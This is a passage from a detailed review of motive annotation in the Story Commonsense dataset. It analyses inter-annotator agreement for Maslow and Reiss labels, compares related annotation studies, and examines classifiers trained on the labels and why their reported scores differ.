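P(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which one annotator chose *a* and the other chose *b*, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares for each label on its own. NPMI is 1 if the labels always occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never do. Suppose each annotator chooses food 5% of the time and both choose it 3% of the time. By chance, both would choose it 0.25% of the time, so they agree on it twelve times as often as expected, and NPMI is ln 12 / −ln 0.03, or 0.71.

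The actual value for food is 0.67, the highest of any label. These are the values for two annotators who choose the same label. (The matrix lists safety under the name tranquility.)

| Agreement on the same label | Reiss labels |
|---|---|
| 0.56 to 0.67 | Food 0.67, romance 0.65, rest 0.56 |
| 0.39 to 0.48 | Family 0.48, health 0.45, savings 0.45, safety 0.42, competition 0.42, curiosity 0.40, social contact 0.39 |
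| 0.24 to 0.27 | Serenity 0.27, idealism 0.26, power 0.25, order 0.24 |
| 0.11 to 0.18 | Independence 0.18, status 0.18, approval 0.16, honor 0.14, belonging 0.11 |

Annotators agreed most on motives that the sentence itself usually reveals by mentioning a meal, a date or a bed. They agreed least on labels such as status, approval, honor and belonging, which mostly concern how a person wants to stand with other people. A man who wears a suit to a wedding may want to impress the guests, avoid their disapproval or show respect for the couple, and the suit looks the same in each case. This weakens the case for using the lists as a value vocabulary. Readers can work out why someone eats lunch without a psychological theory, and the labels would be most useful for the motives that readers had the most trouble identifying.

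Rashkin and colleagues report that most confusions occur between Reiss labels under the same Maslow need, and the NPMI values support this. Of the 171 possible pairs of different Reiss labels, only twelve reach an NPMI of 0.10 in either direction. In ten of those twelve, both labels belong to the same need, as with approval and status, competition and power, health and safety, and independence and curiosity. Part of this pattern results from the nesting of Reiss labels under Maslow needs.

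The same values also show that two labels under one need aren't necessarily similar. Annotators confused health with savings less often than chance would predict, although both come under stability. The same is true of food and rest, which also share a need. Readers can easily tell a visit to the dentist from a deposit in a savings account, but a machine that recorded only "stability" would lose that distinction.

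Annotators strongly confused only two pairs of desires that fall under different needs: serenity with rest (0.15), and idealism with honor (0.11 in one direction and 0.17 in the other). Rashkin and colleagues describe serenity as mental relaxation and rest as physical relaxation. A woman who takes a hot bath after work could want both, but the scheme places serenity under spiritual growth and rest under physiological needs. The confusion is worse for honor, because when one annotator chose it, the other chose idealism about as often, relative to chance, as honor (0.14).

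Belonging has a similar problem. Its value with itself is 0.11, and its value with social contact is almost the same. It also overlaps with approval, which comes under a different need. Paul and Frank found that belonging, approval and social contact often appear together in the data, and took this as a sign that belonging relates to both love and esteem.

The matrix shows some agreement as confusion because Rashkin and colleagues split the count evenly when an annotator chose several labels. If two annotators both choose family and food for the narrator's last decision, they agree perfectly, but the matrix records a quarter of a count each for family with family, food with food, family with food, and food with family, so half of the total appears as confusion. Some of the stronger confusions may therefore come from acts that have two motives. In one story quoted by Paul and Frank, a girl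 named Liv loves painting, but her school has no art classes, so she and her friends start an art club and make her its president. The agreed labels are independence, curiosity and social contact, and all three seem right.

### Whether alpha is too strict

These alpha values are very low by the usual standards. The values for the Maslow needs and the Reiss labels are both less than half of 0.667, the minimum even for tentative conclusions. A small sample can't be the reason, because Story Commonsense has more than 15,000 labelled pairs with a motive. In an example from the ATLAS.ti software manual's page *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, 139 codings are enough to test for an alpha of 0.8 with four equally common codes.

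Rashkin and colleagues anticipated criticism of the agreement scores. They argued that the scores are hard to interpret by themselves because the categories are uneven, annotators may choose similar but different categories, one list is nested in the other, and annotators could choose several labels. Each reason has some merit, but some are stronger defenses of the labels than others.

Alpha falls when some categories are used much more often than others, and kappa has the same weakness, as University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* explains. Xie (2013) traces the discovery to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti, and treats it as a reason not to rely on kappa as a general measure. The effect here is large. If annotators used a Reiss label on half of all lines and still agreed 91% of the time, expected disagreement would be 0.5 and alpha would be 1 − 0.09/0.5, or 0.82,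 which is above the usual threshold of 0.8.

The label in the balanced case would also be much better, though, because a second annotator would repeat a first one's yes 91% of the time, compared with about 29% in the actual data. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) mentions Cicchetti and Feinstein's suggestion that researchers may want to look at agreement on positive and negative answers separately. By the rough arithmetic above, annotators repeat each other's "no" about 95% of the time for a Reiss label and 85% for a Maslow need. The imbalance explains why the two statistics look so different, but the low agreement on yes answers is still a problem, because those answers identify what somebody wants.

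If we compare only the needs, confusions between Reiss labels under the same need, such as approval and status, no longer count as disagreements. Agreement improves, but alpha rises only from 0.24 to about 0.30, and the repeat rate from about 29% to about 45%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which broad need lies behind an act.

Researchers could also use a weighted version of alpha, which penalizes some disagreements less than others. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted measures may suit many annotation tasks better than the more familiar kappa, but that they make the result even harder to interpret. For Story Commonsense, the weights would be difficult to choose. Weights based on Maslow's needs would treat serenity and rest as far apart, while weights based on the annotators' own confusions would treat them as close.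 The second method would be circular, because it would use the annotators' disagreements to decide how much those same disagreements count.

Annotators could choose several labels for each act, and alpha treats every unchosen label as a "no". Suppose Ben and Cleo both think Nora baked her cake partly to be liked and partly to be admired, but each ticks only the motive that seems more important, and they choose differently. Alpha then counts two disagreements, even though Ben and Cleo understood the act in the same way. This could easily happen in Story Commonsense, where annotators chose barely more than one need per act.

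### Error or several true motives

If an act has several motives, two annotators can choose different labels and both be right. Low alpha would then reflect the complexity of human motives as well as careless work or vague categories. Artstein argues for using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject an annotation scheme. He notes that a single overall coefficient can hide differences between items, between annotators, and between easy and hard labels.

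The annotations of the cousin's story contain both kinds of disagreement, which alpha counts in the same way. The cousin may well have cooked breakfast both to prove himself and to show appreciation, so an annotator who chose esteem and one who chose love could both be right. But "to kick him out" can't explain why the narrator let him stay.

A third source of some disagreement is lines that contain no intentional act. Paul and Frank's example "Tom lost his job", which the dataset labels with "order", looks like something that happened to Tom. The instructions should have excluded it, much as they excluded "Alex trips". Some such lines were kept because only two of four votes were needed, and the annotators could not agree on a right answer about Tom's motive because there isn't one.

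We could find out how much of the disagreement is harmless by showing annotators each other's labels and asking whether they also fit. If one annotator chose love and another, who chose something else, agrees that love fits too, they don't really disagree. The pipeline had no such step. The free text helps a little, because it sometimes shows whether two people had the same motive in mind. If two annotators both write "to have company", but one then chooses family and the other social contact, they have read the story in the same way and disagree only about which label fits.

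If a character has two or three true motives and each annotator tends to report only one, the majority rule is a bad way to produce correct answers, because it deletes any true motive that only one annotator mentioned. By the rough estimate above, it deletes at least two-fifths of the Reiss labels that annotators chose, and a program that gives one of those labels is marked wrong. So the more we excuse the low agreement in this way, the less we can trust the majority labels as a standard for scoring programs. If the single votes are mostly mistakes instead, the majority labels look more reliable, but the annotators were often wrong.

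Researchers don't have to use the majority rule. Paul and Frank note that the dataset includes each worker's original answers, so a researcher could record that two out of three readers saw love in an act and one saw esteem. For a value vocabulary, this would be more faithful to the readers' answers than a single agreed label, and a machine could use it to judge how sure to be. It would also take more work, because several readers would have to label every act.

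Better training might reduce the disagreement. Chung and colleagues, who later reported higher agreement, used three computer science graduate students who had experience annotating tests about other people's mental states. A researcher with a background in psychology explained the categories to them, and they received feedback on typical errors during their first hundred items. Such training should remove answers like "to kick him out", but it can also raise agreement by teaching everybody the same convention. If a trainer tells Ana, Ben and Cleo that gifts of food always count as love, they will all label Nora's cake as love, even if she baked it to show off.

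## Annotation studies that used other motive lists or free text

The low agreement in Story Commonsense could come from the motive lists, from how Rashkin and colleagues collected the labels, or from how little a five-sentence story reveals about its characters' motives. One dataset can't separate these causes. Other projects changed the list, the annotators or the kind of text, and some found much higher agreement.

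### The need behind a good or bad event

In *Human Needs Categorization of Affective Events Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, Ding and Riloff (2018) labelled events from personal blogs that are good or bad for the person concerned, such as "I got fired". Annotators had to say which human need makes the event good or bad. Ding (2018) explains in *Affective polarity recognition and human needs categorization for affective events* that a broken leg is bad because it violates the need to be physically healthy. The annotators' question is easier than the one in Story Commonsense because it doesn't require anybody to have wanted anything. "Tom lost his job" has no motive for annotators to find, but the event plainly affects Tom's finances.

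Ding and Riloff defined their own list of seven needs, drawing on Maslow and on the Fundamental Human Needs of Manfred Max-Neef and colleagues, a theory meant to help communities identify their strengths and weaknesses. They added two categories for events that fit none of the seven.

| Category | What it covers | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Air, food, water, sleep | 4% |
| Health | Being physically healthy and safe | 10% |
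| Leisure | Fun, relaxation, the enjoyment of beauty | 14% |
| Social | Family and friends; self-esteem; the respect of others | 20% |
| Finance | Income, possessions, a satisfying job | 5% |
| Cognition | Skills, knowledge, clear thinking | 5% |
| Freedom | Moving about freely; getting things and services in time | 1% |
| Emotion | An explicit feeling or opinion | 24% |
| None | Everything else | 18% |

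The social category combines Maslow's love needs with most of his esteem needs. Ben and Cleo disagreed about whether Nora's cake was a bid for affection or respect, but on this list they would both have chosen "social".

Three people each labeled 559 events, choosing one category per event. Cohen's kappa was 0.69, 0.66 and 0.65 for the three pairs of annotators, close to the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Given how common each category is, two people would agree by chance on about 16% of events, so these kappas imply that two annotators chose the same category about 72% of the time. The comparable estimate for Maslow's needs in Story Commonsense was 45%. Ding and Riloff discarded the 17 events (3%) that received three different labels.

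The list is probably not the only reason the annotators agreed. They labelled about two-fifths of the events "emotion" or "none", and it takes no theory of needs to see that "I was thrilled" expresses a feeling. Ding and Riloff don't report agreement for the needs alone. The annotators also saw each event without the blog post around it, and were supposed to label its most common interpretation. Someone who wants to avoid military service might welcome a broken leg, but annotators who don't know about the military service have no reason to disagree. Finally, the annotators were not anonymous crowd workers, and one of them, Tianyu Jiang, co-wrote the paper that describes the categories in detail.

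Ding and Riloff published a confusion matrix for their classifier but not for their annotators. The classifier had trouble separating "none" from the other labels, and it often chose "emotion" where the correct label was leisure or social. The guidelines reserved "emotion" for cases with no event beyond the feeling, so "I'm worried about my mom" counts as social.

Ding, Riloff and Feng (2019), in *Improving Human Needs Categorization of Events with Semantic Classification*, later raised the classifier's average F1 on the same events from 62% to 66%. Among the needs, it did best on social (78%) and physiological (76%) and worst on finance (53%). The concrete name "finance" doesn't help much because the category has a surprising boundary. It includes possessions, so "my clock is wrong" belongs there.

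### Six of Reiss's desires in posts with pictures

*Beyond Emotion* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2022) uses only some of Reiss's names for desires. Its dataset contains 9,190 pairs of an image and a short text from Twitter, Flickr and Getty Images. Each pair is labelled with family, romance, vengeance, curiosity, tranquility, social contact or no desire. Researchers still use the dataset as a benchmark, for example in *Beyond Words* (2025).

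All six desires come from Reiss's sixteen. Jia and colleagues write that they wanted desires connected with emotion and "divorced from the need for survival", which explains why they left out eating but not why they left out status, honor or power. They say only that they chose six typical desires "empirically", after trying to collect and analyse raw posts.

The choice removed eight of the nine Reiss labels with the weakest annotator agreement in Story Commonsense. The other, serenity, corresponds to tranquility among the six.

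The way Jia and colleagues found their posts should also have helped the annotators. They searched for words that express Reiss's desires and kept results from the first ten pages, preferring images of people with visible facial expressions. "Couple", "mother" and "father" are among the most common words in the posts labelled with a desire. A caption about a mother and her son gives an annotator a strong hint. So does a staged photograph, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images are staged.

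Five students labelled the posts. Jia and colleagues wanted 90% agreement on fifty practice posts, but average agreement over the whole dataset was 71.4%, and kappa was 0.53. The majority label was "none" for 49% of posts, so someone who always answered "none" would match the majority that often. Kappa for the same annotators' emotion labels was 0.56, only slightly higher than for desires, and Story Commonsense showed a similar pattern.

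Jia and colleagues don't say clearly which labels annotators confused most often. They report the greatest "differences" between vengeance, none and tranquility. This probably means that annotators often disagreed about which of the three applied to a post, because the paper uses the same wording for neutral and happy posts, which were hard to tell apart. Vengeance and tranquility are the two rarest desires, at 4% of posts each. The definition of tranquility probably added to the confusion, because it covers the wish for security, protection or company, and the wish for company overlaps with social contact.

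Jia and colleagues then had three other undergraduates label fifty new posts with the same list, and their average kappa was 0.80. With so few posts, this figure is uncertain by roughly 0.15 in either direction, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.53. Something about the posts, the annotators or the instructions must have made a large difference, but Jia and colleagues don't describe the second round in enough detail to say what it was.

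### Psychologists' coding of picture stories

Personality psychologists have been reading motives in stories for much longer. In the Picture Story Exercise, people write short stories about ambiguous pictures, and coders check each sentence for signs of three implicit motives, which are needs the writer may not be conscious of. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* defines achievement as the need to accomplish something difficult against a high standard, power as the need to have an impact on others, and affiliation as the need for positive relationships. The coders learn from a scoring manual, such as David Winter's 1994 manual, and practise on stories that experts have already scored.

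These psychologists use stories to learn about the people who write them. Someone who repeatedly writes about people who want to win gets a higher achievement score, and nobody has to decide what motivates any particular character.

Studies usually report agreement as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between writers rather than between coders. The supplement to *Automatic Implicit Motives Codings are at Least as Accurate as Humans'* collects published values. In studies that give the reliability of a single coder, the average is 0.82 for affiliation, 0.81 for achievement and 0.75 for power, with individual results for power as low as 0.65.

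These values describe a person's total score, and totals can agree much better than the labels behind them. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same forty sentences by one writer and each mark ten for power, but only five of their choices match. Both give the writer a score of ten. They agree on 75% of the individual sentences, and chance agreement would be 62.5%, so kappa is only 0.33, about the same as for Story Commonsense.

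The same supplement shows how large this effect is in practice, though it compares a trained program with human coders, not two humans. The ICC for each person's total, based on about 38 sentences, is 0.85 for power, 0.80 for achievement and 0.90 for affiliation. For single sentences it falls to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.74. The single-sentence values are the better comparison for a motive label, and they are still about twice as high as the alphas in Story Commonsense.

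Researchers have long tried to automate motive coding because coding by hand is so slow. Schultheiss (2013), in *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, found that counts of certain kinds of words were related to human coders' motive scores. According to Ring (2026), in *Motivational Computing*, early methods based on word lists did not match human coders closely, and neural networks trained on coded text did better. Johannßen, Biemann and Scheffer, in *Reviving a psychometric measure*, had already applied another kind of machine learning to a related exercise, the Operant Motive Test, using over 200,000 labelled answers from 40,000 people. Their classifier reached an F-score of 80%, and pairs of human annotators had an ICC of 0.85.

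Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, also had three new coders relabel the sentences on which their programs and the original coders strongly disagreed. The new coders agreed with the programs in 85% of cases, so many of the disagreements were probably mistakes by the original coders. They can be called mistakes because the manual defines what counts as power or achievement. Story Commonsense has no comparable standard for deciding whether the cousin cooked breakfast for love or for esteem.

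Training can also produce agreement that an ordinary reader would find odd, such as labelling a contest for power as achievement. Two sentences in the supplement describe presidential elections as duels between the candidates, one of them John F. Kennedy. One new coder labelled both as power, which seems natural for people who are trying to become president. The original coders and the other two new coders chose achievement, although one of them added power.

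The scores have outside support that Story Commonsense lacks. Nilsson and colleagues reproduced two classic experiments in which psychologists aroused a motive before people wrote their stories, and the programs' scores changed as expected. This supports using the scores to measure a writer's motives over a whole set of stories, but it doesn't show that the label on any single sentence is right.

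A value vocabulary would also need far more than three motives. With only three, most of the dentist visits, naps and savings deposits that are common in Story Commonsense would get no label. Ring and colleagues trained their latest model on over 350,000 sentences, but it still had trouble with idioms, metaphors and less explicit meanings. Ring advises researchers to keep checking the model's scores by hand.

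### Motives in the annotator's own words

Three other datasets don't use a list of motives. Hannah Rashkin, Maarten Sap and Yejin Choi worked on two of them, *Event2Mind* (2018) and *ATOMIC* (2019), as well as on Story Commonsense. For Event2Mind, crowd workers read about 25,000 short phrases, such as "X drinks coffee in the morning", and wrote down X's likely intent, such as to stay awake. ATOMIC has more than 800,000 if-then statements and separates what people intended by an act from what they want afterwards. For example, if X pays Y a compliment, X wanted to be nice.

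The phrases in both datasets appear without context, as Ding and Riloff's events do. "To stay awake" is a typical reason for drinking coffee, and X does not refer to a particular person whose reason might be different.

*GLUCOSE* (2020), by Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues, uses short stories from the same public collection as Story Commonsense. Workers explained a chosen sentence by completing templates for ten kinds of causal link, one of which is the emotion or basic human drive behind an act. The template had a fixed place for the drive, which workers supplied themselves. They wrote each explanation twice, once about the character and once as a general rule. For example, a boy on a bicycle swerves away from a car because he wants safety, and the general rule is that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous.

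Rashkin, Sap and Choi published Event2Mind in the same year as Story Commonsense, so their use of free text in Event2Mind doesn't show that they had rejected lists.

Agreement on free-text answers can't be measured with kappa in the usual way. Researchers can instead ask other readers whether an answer is plausible, so several different explanations of the same action can all count as good. But vague answers pass this test easily. Most readers would accept that a person who compliments someone wants to be nice, even if they disagree about whether the person likes the listener or hopes for a favour.

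The coffee drinker raises the same problem. She may want to stay awake because she has an exam or because she is driving all night, and Maslow's list would probably put these reasons under different needs. Annotators can avoid disagreeing about the need by writing only "to stay awake", but anyone who later converts the phrase into a label still has to choose a need without knowing her reason.

### List length, category boundaries and training

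The agreement figures are roughly comparable where annotators judged single items. If each item has exactly one label, Fleiss's kappa is a weighted average of the yes-or-no kappas for each category, so it is on much the same scale as the average alphas from Story Commonsense. The ICC for picture stories is not comparable with these figures because it describes totals.

| Study | Categories | What annotators read | Annotators | Agreement |
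|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Commonsense, Maslow needs | 5 | A line and the story before it | Crowd workers with a tutorial | Alpha 0.30 |
| Story Commonsense, Reiss labels | 19 | The same | The same | Alpha 0.24 |
| Ding and Riloff | 9 | An event without its context | Three people, including a co-author of the category definitions | Kappa 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Jia and colleagues, full dataset | 7 | A short text with a picture | Five students | Kappa 0.53 |
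| Jia and colleagues, later check | 7 | The same kind of post | Three other students | Kappa 0.80 |
| Picture Story Exercise | 3 | All of one writer's stories | Trained coders | ICC 0.75 to 0.82 |

The length of the list explains little of this. Annotators agreed more on Ding and Riloff's nine categories than on Maslow's five needs, and within Story Commonsense, going from five needs to nineteen labels lowered alpha by only 0.06. That last comparison somewhat favors the longer list, because the annotators chose a Reiss label only after choosing a need. Still, dataset builders have little reason to expect much better agreement just from cutting the number of labels.

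Where the categories divide motives seems to matter more. Ding and Riloff put affection and respect in one category, and Jia and colleagues left out status, honor, power and acceptance. Neither team asked annotators to decide what kind of standing a character wants with other people, which was the hardest judgement in Story Commonsense. Omitting that decision makes labelling easier but removes a distinction that a machine may need.

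Studies of picture stories suggest that readers can learn to make such distinctions. Power and affiliation both concern a person's relations with others, and trained coders distinguish them fairly well, though power is usually harder to code. But coders need a manual, weeks or months of practice, and a set of conventions that untrained readers may not share.

We can't tell from these studies how much better the Story Commonsense annotators would have done with the same training, because the texts differ too much. Psychologists choose pictures that tend to bring out the motives they want to measure, and even then agreement depends heavily on the picture. In the supplement to Nilsson and colleagues' paper, the program's agreement with human coders on achievement had an ICC of 0.86 for stories about a picture called "Applause" and only 0.19 for stories about a picture of a couple by a river,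 although the three motives and the method were the same. One likely reason is that few people write about achievement when they see a couple by a river, so the writers' scores hardly differ and small errors lower the ICC a lot.

That gap of 0.67 is larger than any difference between the studies in the table. To separate the effect of the list from the effect of training, researchers would have to give the same stories to trained and untrained annotators, with each group using both a short list and a long one.

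## Experiments with classifiers trained on the labels

The labels in Story Commonsense could be useful despite the low agreement between annotators. Annotators who disagree about single acts may still follow patterns, which a program can learn from thousands of their majority labels. Several groups trained programs on these labels between 2018 and 2022. The best published F1 for Maslow's needs rose from 35% to over 60%, but much of that rise seems to come from changes in which lines the researchers scored.

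### One decision per label

Rashkin and colleagues set up the task that later groups adapted. The program receives a sentence, a character and, in most versions, the earlier sentences in which that character appears. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers. For each label, a separate logistic regression uses those numbers to calculate a probability, and the program assigns the label if the probability is high enough. Predicting Maslow's needs and predicting the Reiss labels are separate tasks, so a program can assign "food" in one and reject "physiological" in the other.

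The researchers trained their classifiers on four-fifths of the labelled development set and used the remaining fifth to choose settings. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers. For one label, with *y* equal to 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not, and *ŷ* as the predicted probability, the loss is

loss = −[γ × *y* × ln *ŷ* + (1 − γ) × (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *ŷ*)], where γ = 1 − e^(−√P)

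and P is the share of training items that have the label. (The published version leaves out the minus sign.) The weight γ sets the cost of missing a correct label, and 1 − γ sets the cost of adding a wrong one.

A weight like this is normally meant to keep a program from ignoring rare labels, but the printed formula has the opposite effect. Love is correct for about 11% of items, which gives a γ of 0.29. For belonging, at 0.14%, γ is only 0.04, so a program is barely penalized for never choosing it. Paul and Frank print the inverse, 1 / (1 − e^(−√P)), which gives rare labels more weight. But their weight is always above 1, so the second term changes sign and rewards the program for assigning wrong labels. A program trained that way would assign every label to every item. Theirs didn't, so their code presumably differs from the printed formula, and the same may be true of the 2018 version.

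### The first programs

Rashkin and colleagues compared six encoders. The simplest, TF-IDF, counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. GloVe represents each word as a list of numbers based on which other words it tends to appear with. An LSTM processes the words in order, and a CNN detects informative short sequences of words. The last two, the recurrent entity network and the neural process network, keep a separate memory for each character and update it after every sentence.

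The table gives F1 in percent, with Maslow's needs first and the Reiss labels second.

| Encoder | Sentence alone | With the character's earlier sentences | With pretraining as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 24.9 / 19.5 | 32.0 / 22.5 | – |
| GloVe | 27.2 / 17.7 | 31.2 / 20.6 | – |
| LSTM | 29.0 / 19.8 | 32.5 / 22.1 | 34.6 / 24.5 |
| CNN | 28.4 / 21.7 | 32.1 / 23.5 | 35.2 / 24.2 |
| Recurrent entity network | – | 32.3 / 19.1 | 33.6 / 20.5 |
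| Neural process network | – | 31.3 / 17.6 | 31.7 / 17.8 |

Tossing a coin for every label gives scores of 13.0 and 3.4, so all of the programs learned something, but none was good. The best program for Maslow's needs found 44% of the correct labels, and 71% of the labels it chose were wrong.

Adding earlier sentences about the character improved the results of every encoder tested with and without them, by 3.5 to 7 points on Maslow's needs and by 2 to 3 on the Reiss labels. We would expect this if motives depend on the story so far, as the band instructor's did. The type of encoder mattered less. With the same context, plain word counts scored within about half a point of the best neural network on Maslow's needs, and the two encoders designed to track characters had no clear advantage.

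The researchers pretrained an encoder to help generate motives, using stories that had free-text motives but no labels, and then reused it in the classifier. This pretraining raised F1 by up to 3 points. The gain may be small because the models were poor at generating motives. On one measure of similarity in meaning to the annotators' motives, the best model's motives scored 58.8, while motives drawn at random from the dataset scored 56.0. On a second measure, the scores were 51.8 and 45.8.

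The best classifiers scored highest on physiological needs and food. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that these categories involve a small set of concrete acts, such as cooking and eating. Annotators also agreed most on food, so the classifiers may have had more consistent labels to learn from as well as more obvious clues.

### Inferring the motive and choosing the label

To label a character's act, a program has to infer what the character wanted and then assign that motive to a category. In one experiment, Rashkin and colleagues removed most of the first step by giving a classifier the annotator's free-text motive, such as "to have company", and having it predict the labels. The classifier used only TF-IDF word counts, but its F1 was 64.8 for Maslow's needs and 48.6 for the Reiss labels.

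The best programs that read the story scored 35.2 on Maslow's needs and 24.5 on the Reiss labels. If we take these figures at face value, knowing the motive closes 46% of the gap to a perfect score on Maslow's needs and 32% on the Reiss labels. The rest of the gap would come from the difficulty of choosing a label for a motive already put into words, so a program that knew exactly what people want would still often choose the wrong label.

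The two experiments also differ in other ways, some of which make the free-text task easier. The researchers scored the free-text classifier against each individual annotator's labels, whereas the classifiers that read the stories had to match the majority. Suppose that Ben explains Nora's cake with "so the neighbours will like her" and ticks love, while Cleo writes "to show off her baking" and ticks esteem. A free-text classifier can get both labels right even though Ben and Cleo disagree about Nora. Its score measures how consistently annotators turn their own words into labels, and it can be high even if they don't agree at all about the story.

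Annotators also wrote the text and chose the labels in the same sitting. Someone who has already decided on "safety" may write "to be safe", which gives the label away. The researchers then kept only explanations by workers who had chosen at least one of the majority labels. Their appendix describes this filter for the emotion labels, and they probably applied it to motives too. The filter removes the most unusual readings. It also leaves no items without a correct label. Most items in the story task had none, so a program could gain points there only by correctly withholding labels.

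Word counting, on the other hand, can lower the score. A TF-IDF model treats "mom" and "mother" as unrelated words, so it can misclassify a phrase that would be obvious to any reader. A model that better captured the meaning of the same phrases would probably score higher, so some of the remaining gap is due to the classifier rather than the categories.

The result still counts in favour of Maslow's needs. Many different workers chose the labels, and a crude program trained on some of their explanations could label others, which would be impossible if each worker used the five needs in their own way. The evidence for the nineteen Reiss labels is weaker, since the program was given the annotator's own description of what the character wanted and still reached an F1 below 50.

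A cleaner test would have a program predict Ben's label from Ana's explanation. If it predicted his label nearly as well as hers, the explanation would express a motive that both annotators put in the same category. If it did much worse, either Ben saw a different motive or he put the same motive in a different category, and comparing his explanation with Ana's would help to tell which. The dataset includes each worker's answers, so the test would need no new annotations.

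### Paths from a word to a need

Paul and Frank thought that programs lacked everyday knowledge. In one of their examples, Timmy waits nearly two hours in line to renew his driver's license and then drives home "after an exhausting day". The correct label is rest, but choosing it requires knowing that exhausting days make people want to rest, which is not stated in the story.

They took such facts from ConceptNet, a large graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are relations such as "causes" or "motivated by". They matched each Reiss label to a node, usually one with the same name. The method then takes these steps for each sentence.

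1. It finds the concepts mentioned in the sentence and in the one before it, and collects the shortest paths that link them to each other and to the nodes for the labels.
2. It adds the immediate neighbours of all these concepts and every link between them. The result is a small graph about one moment in the story.
3. It scores each node by how central it is. One measure, closeness centrality, divides the number of nodes in the small graph by the sum of the node's distances to all the others. Another, personalized PageRank, favours nodes that a random walk would visit often if it kept restarting from the story's words and the labels.
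4. It scores each path by the average of its nodes' scores and keeps the best three paths for each label.
5. A neural network encodes the chosen paths and gives more weight to those that fit the sentence, a technique called attention.
6. A gate, a set of numbers calculated from the text and the paths together, multiplies both and so controls how much of each reaches the final decision.

For Timmy, the program gave weight to the word "exhausting" and to a path from "exhausting" through "fatigue" to "rest", and it chose rest. Without the paths, it had chosen status, approval and order.

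On the Reiss labels, the ConceptNet paths raised F1 from 26.6 to 33.0 when the program used GloVe, but only from 35.4 to 36.7 when it used ELMo, a newer method that represents each word in the context of its sentence. On Maslow's needs, the gains were 3.2 points with GloVe and 1.9 with ELMo. Training on a great deal of ordinary text had probably already given ELMo some of the information that ConceptNet adds.

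Paul and Frank then removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. For these tests they left out the Reiss label "belonging", so the scores are slightly higher.

| Version, with ELMo | F1 |
|---|---|
| Text only, no attention | 36.8 |
| Text with attention to the important words | 37.7 |
| With ranked paths, no gate | 38.1 |
| With ranked paths and the gate | 39.4 |
| With the gate, three random paths per label | 36.6 |
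| With the gate, direct links only | 37.9 |

Random paths did worse than no paths, so ranking the paths matters. The choice of ranking measure made little difference, with closeness centrality alone scoring 39.40 and the best combination of measures scoring 39.44. The paths helped most with labels that are rare in the data, such as honor, idealism and power.

The program can also reach the right labels through odd associations. In the story of Liv's art club, the retrieved paths helped it find all three correct labels, but one path links "president" to "independent" through "country", and another links "curiosity" to "art" through "cat". Paul and Frank asked three experts to judge the top-ranked paths for fifty sentences. The experts found a relevant path in 34% of cases and a partly relevant one in another 24%, though the search for these paths had been given the correct label. A path can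 show which facts the program retrieved, but it doesn't reliably explain why the character acted.

### Why scores jumped after 2018

Paul and Frank reached 61.7 on Maslow's needs with ELMo and the knowledge paths, compared with 35.2 for the best program of the year before. Their method can't account for most of the gain. Their plain version, which had no knowledge paths and used the same GloVe vectors as in 2018, scored 53.5, compared with 32.5 for a similar LSTM that year. The main addition to the LSTM was attention to the important words, which added about 2 points with GloVe in their tests on the Reiss labels.

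A more likely explanation is that the two studies scored different items. In the 2018 test set, random guessing had a precision of 7.45%, so that share of the correct yes-or-no answers were yes. With five needs, each item had an average of 0.37 correct labels, so at least 63% of the items had none. Paul and Frank seem to have tested only on the 6,821 lines with an agreed need, which excludes every line with no correct label.

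F1 depends heavily on whether the test includes items with no correct label. A program that assigned all five needs to every item, without using the story, would have an F1 of 13.9 on the 2018 items. If every item has at least one correct label out of five, the same program's precision is at least 20% and its F1 at least 33, close to that of the best real program of 2018.

Lee, Pacheco and Goldwasser (2021), in *Modeling Human Mental States with an Entity-based Narrative Graph*, rebuilt Paul and Frank's model to compare it with their own. The rebuilt model scored 33.5 on Maslow's needs and 18.6 on the Reiss labels, compared with published scores of 59.8 and 35.4. Lee and colleagues say the two sets of results are not directly comparable, for two reasons. The earlier work handled the annotators' ratings differently, but only the emotion labels have ratings. Lee and colleagues also searched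 less widely for good settings, but that seems too small a difference to explain a drop of 26 points. The published scores are for the model without ConceptNet, and it is unclear whether the rebuilt model used ConceptNet paths.

Lee and colleagues' own method also uses a graph, but theirs represents the story. Each node is a character taking part in an event. Links connect neighbouring sentences, successive appearances of the same character, and events related by time, contrast or cause. The language model RoBERTa processes the text for each node together with the names of all possible labels. A graph network then passes information along the links, so that what happened to Nora in the first sentence can affect the label for what she does in the fourth. Before training on labels, they also trained parts of the system on about 90,000 unlabelled stories from the same collection, for example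 by hiding words or links for the system to predict.

| Program | Lines with an agreed need | F1 for always saying yes (Maslow) | F1, Maslow | F1, Reiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2018 | At most 37% | 13.9 | 35.2 | 24.5 |
| Paul and Frank, with paths | Apparently all | At least 33 | 61.7 | 36.7 |
| Paul and Frank's model, rebuilt by Lee and colleagues | 55% | At least 20 | 33.5 | 18.6 |
| Best earlier model, rebuilt by Lee and colleagues | 55% | At least 20 | 45.1 | 34.0 |
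| Lee and colleagues, best version for each list | 55% | At least 20 | 48.5 | 37.2 |

The 55% is the share of nodes with a Maslow label, according to Lee and colleagues. They copy the 2018 scores into their results, but the 2018 test set can't have had that many labelled lines, so even this comparison may involve different items. The last three rows are safe to compare with each other. The best earlier model, by Radhika Gaonkar and colleagues, also takes the label names as input, and it beat the rebuilt version of Paul and Frank's model by 10 points on Maslow's needs when both used RoBERTa. The two models differ in other ways, but Lee and colleagues say their preliminary tests confirmed the value of the names. If so, "esteem" and "curiosity" work partly as ordinary English words whose meaning a language model has already learned.

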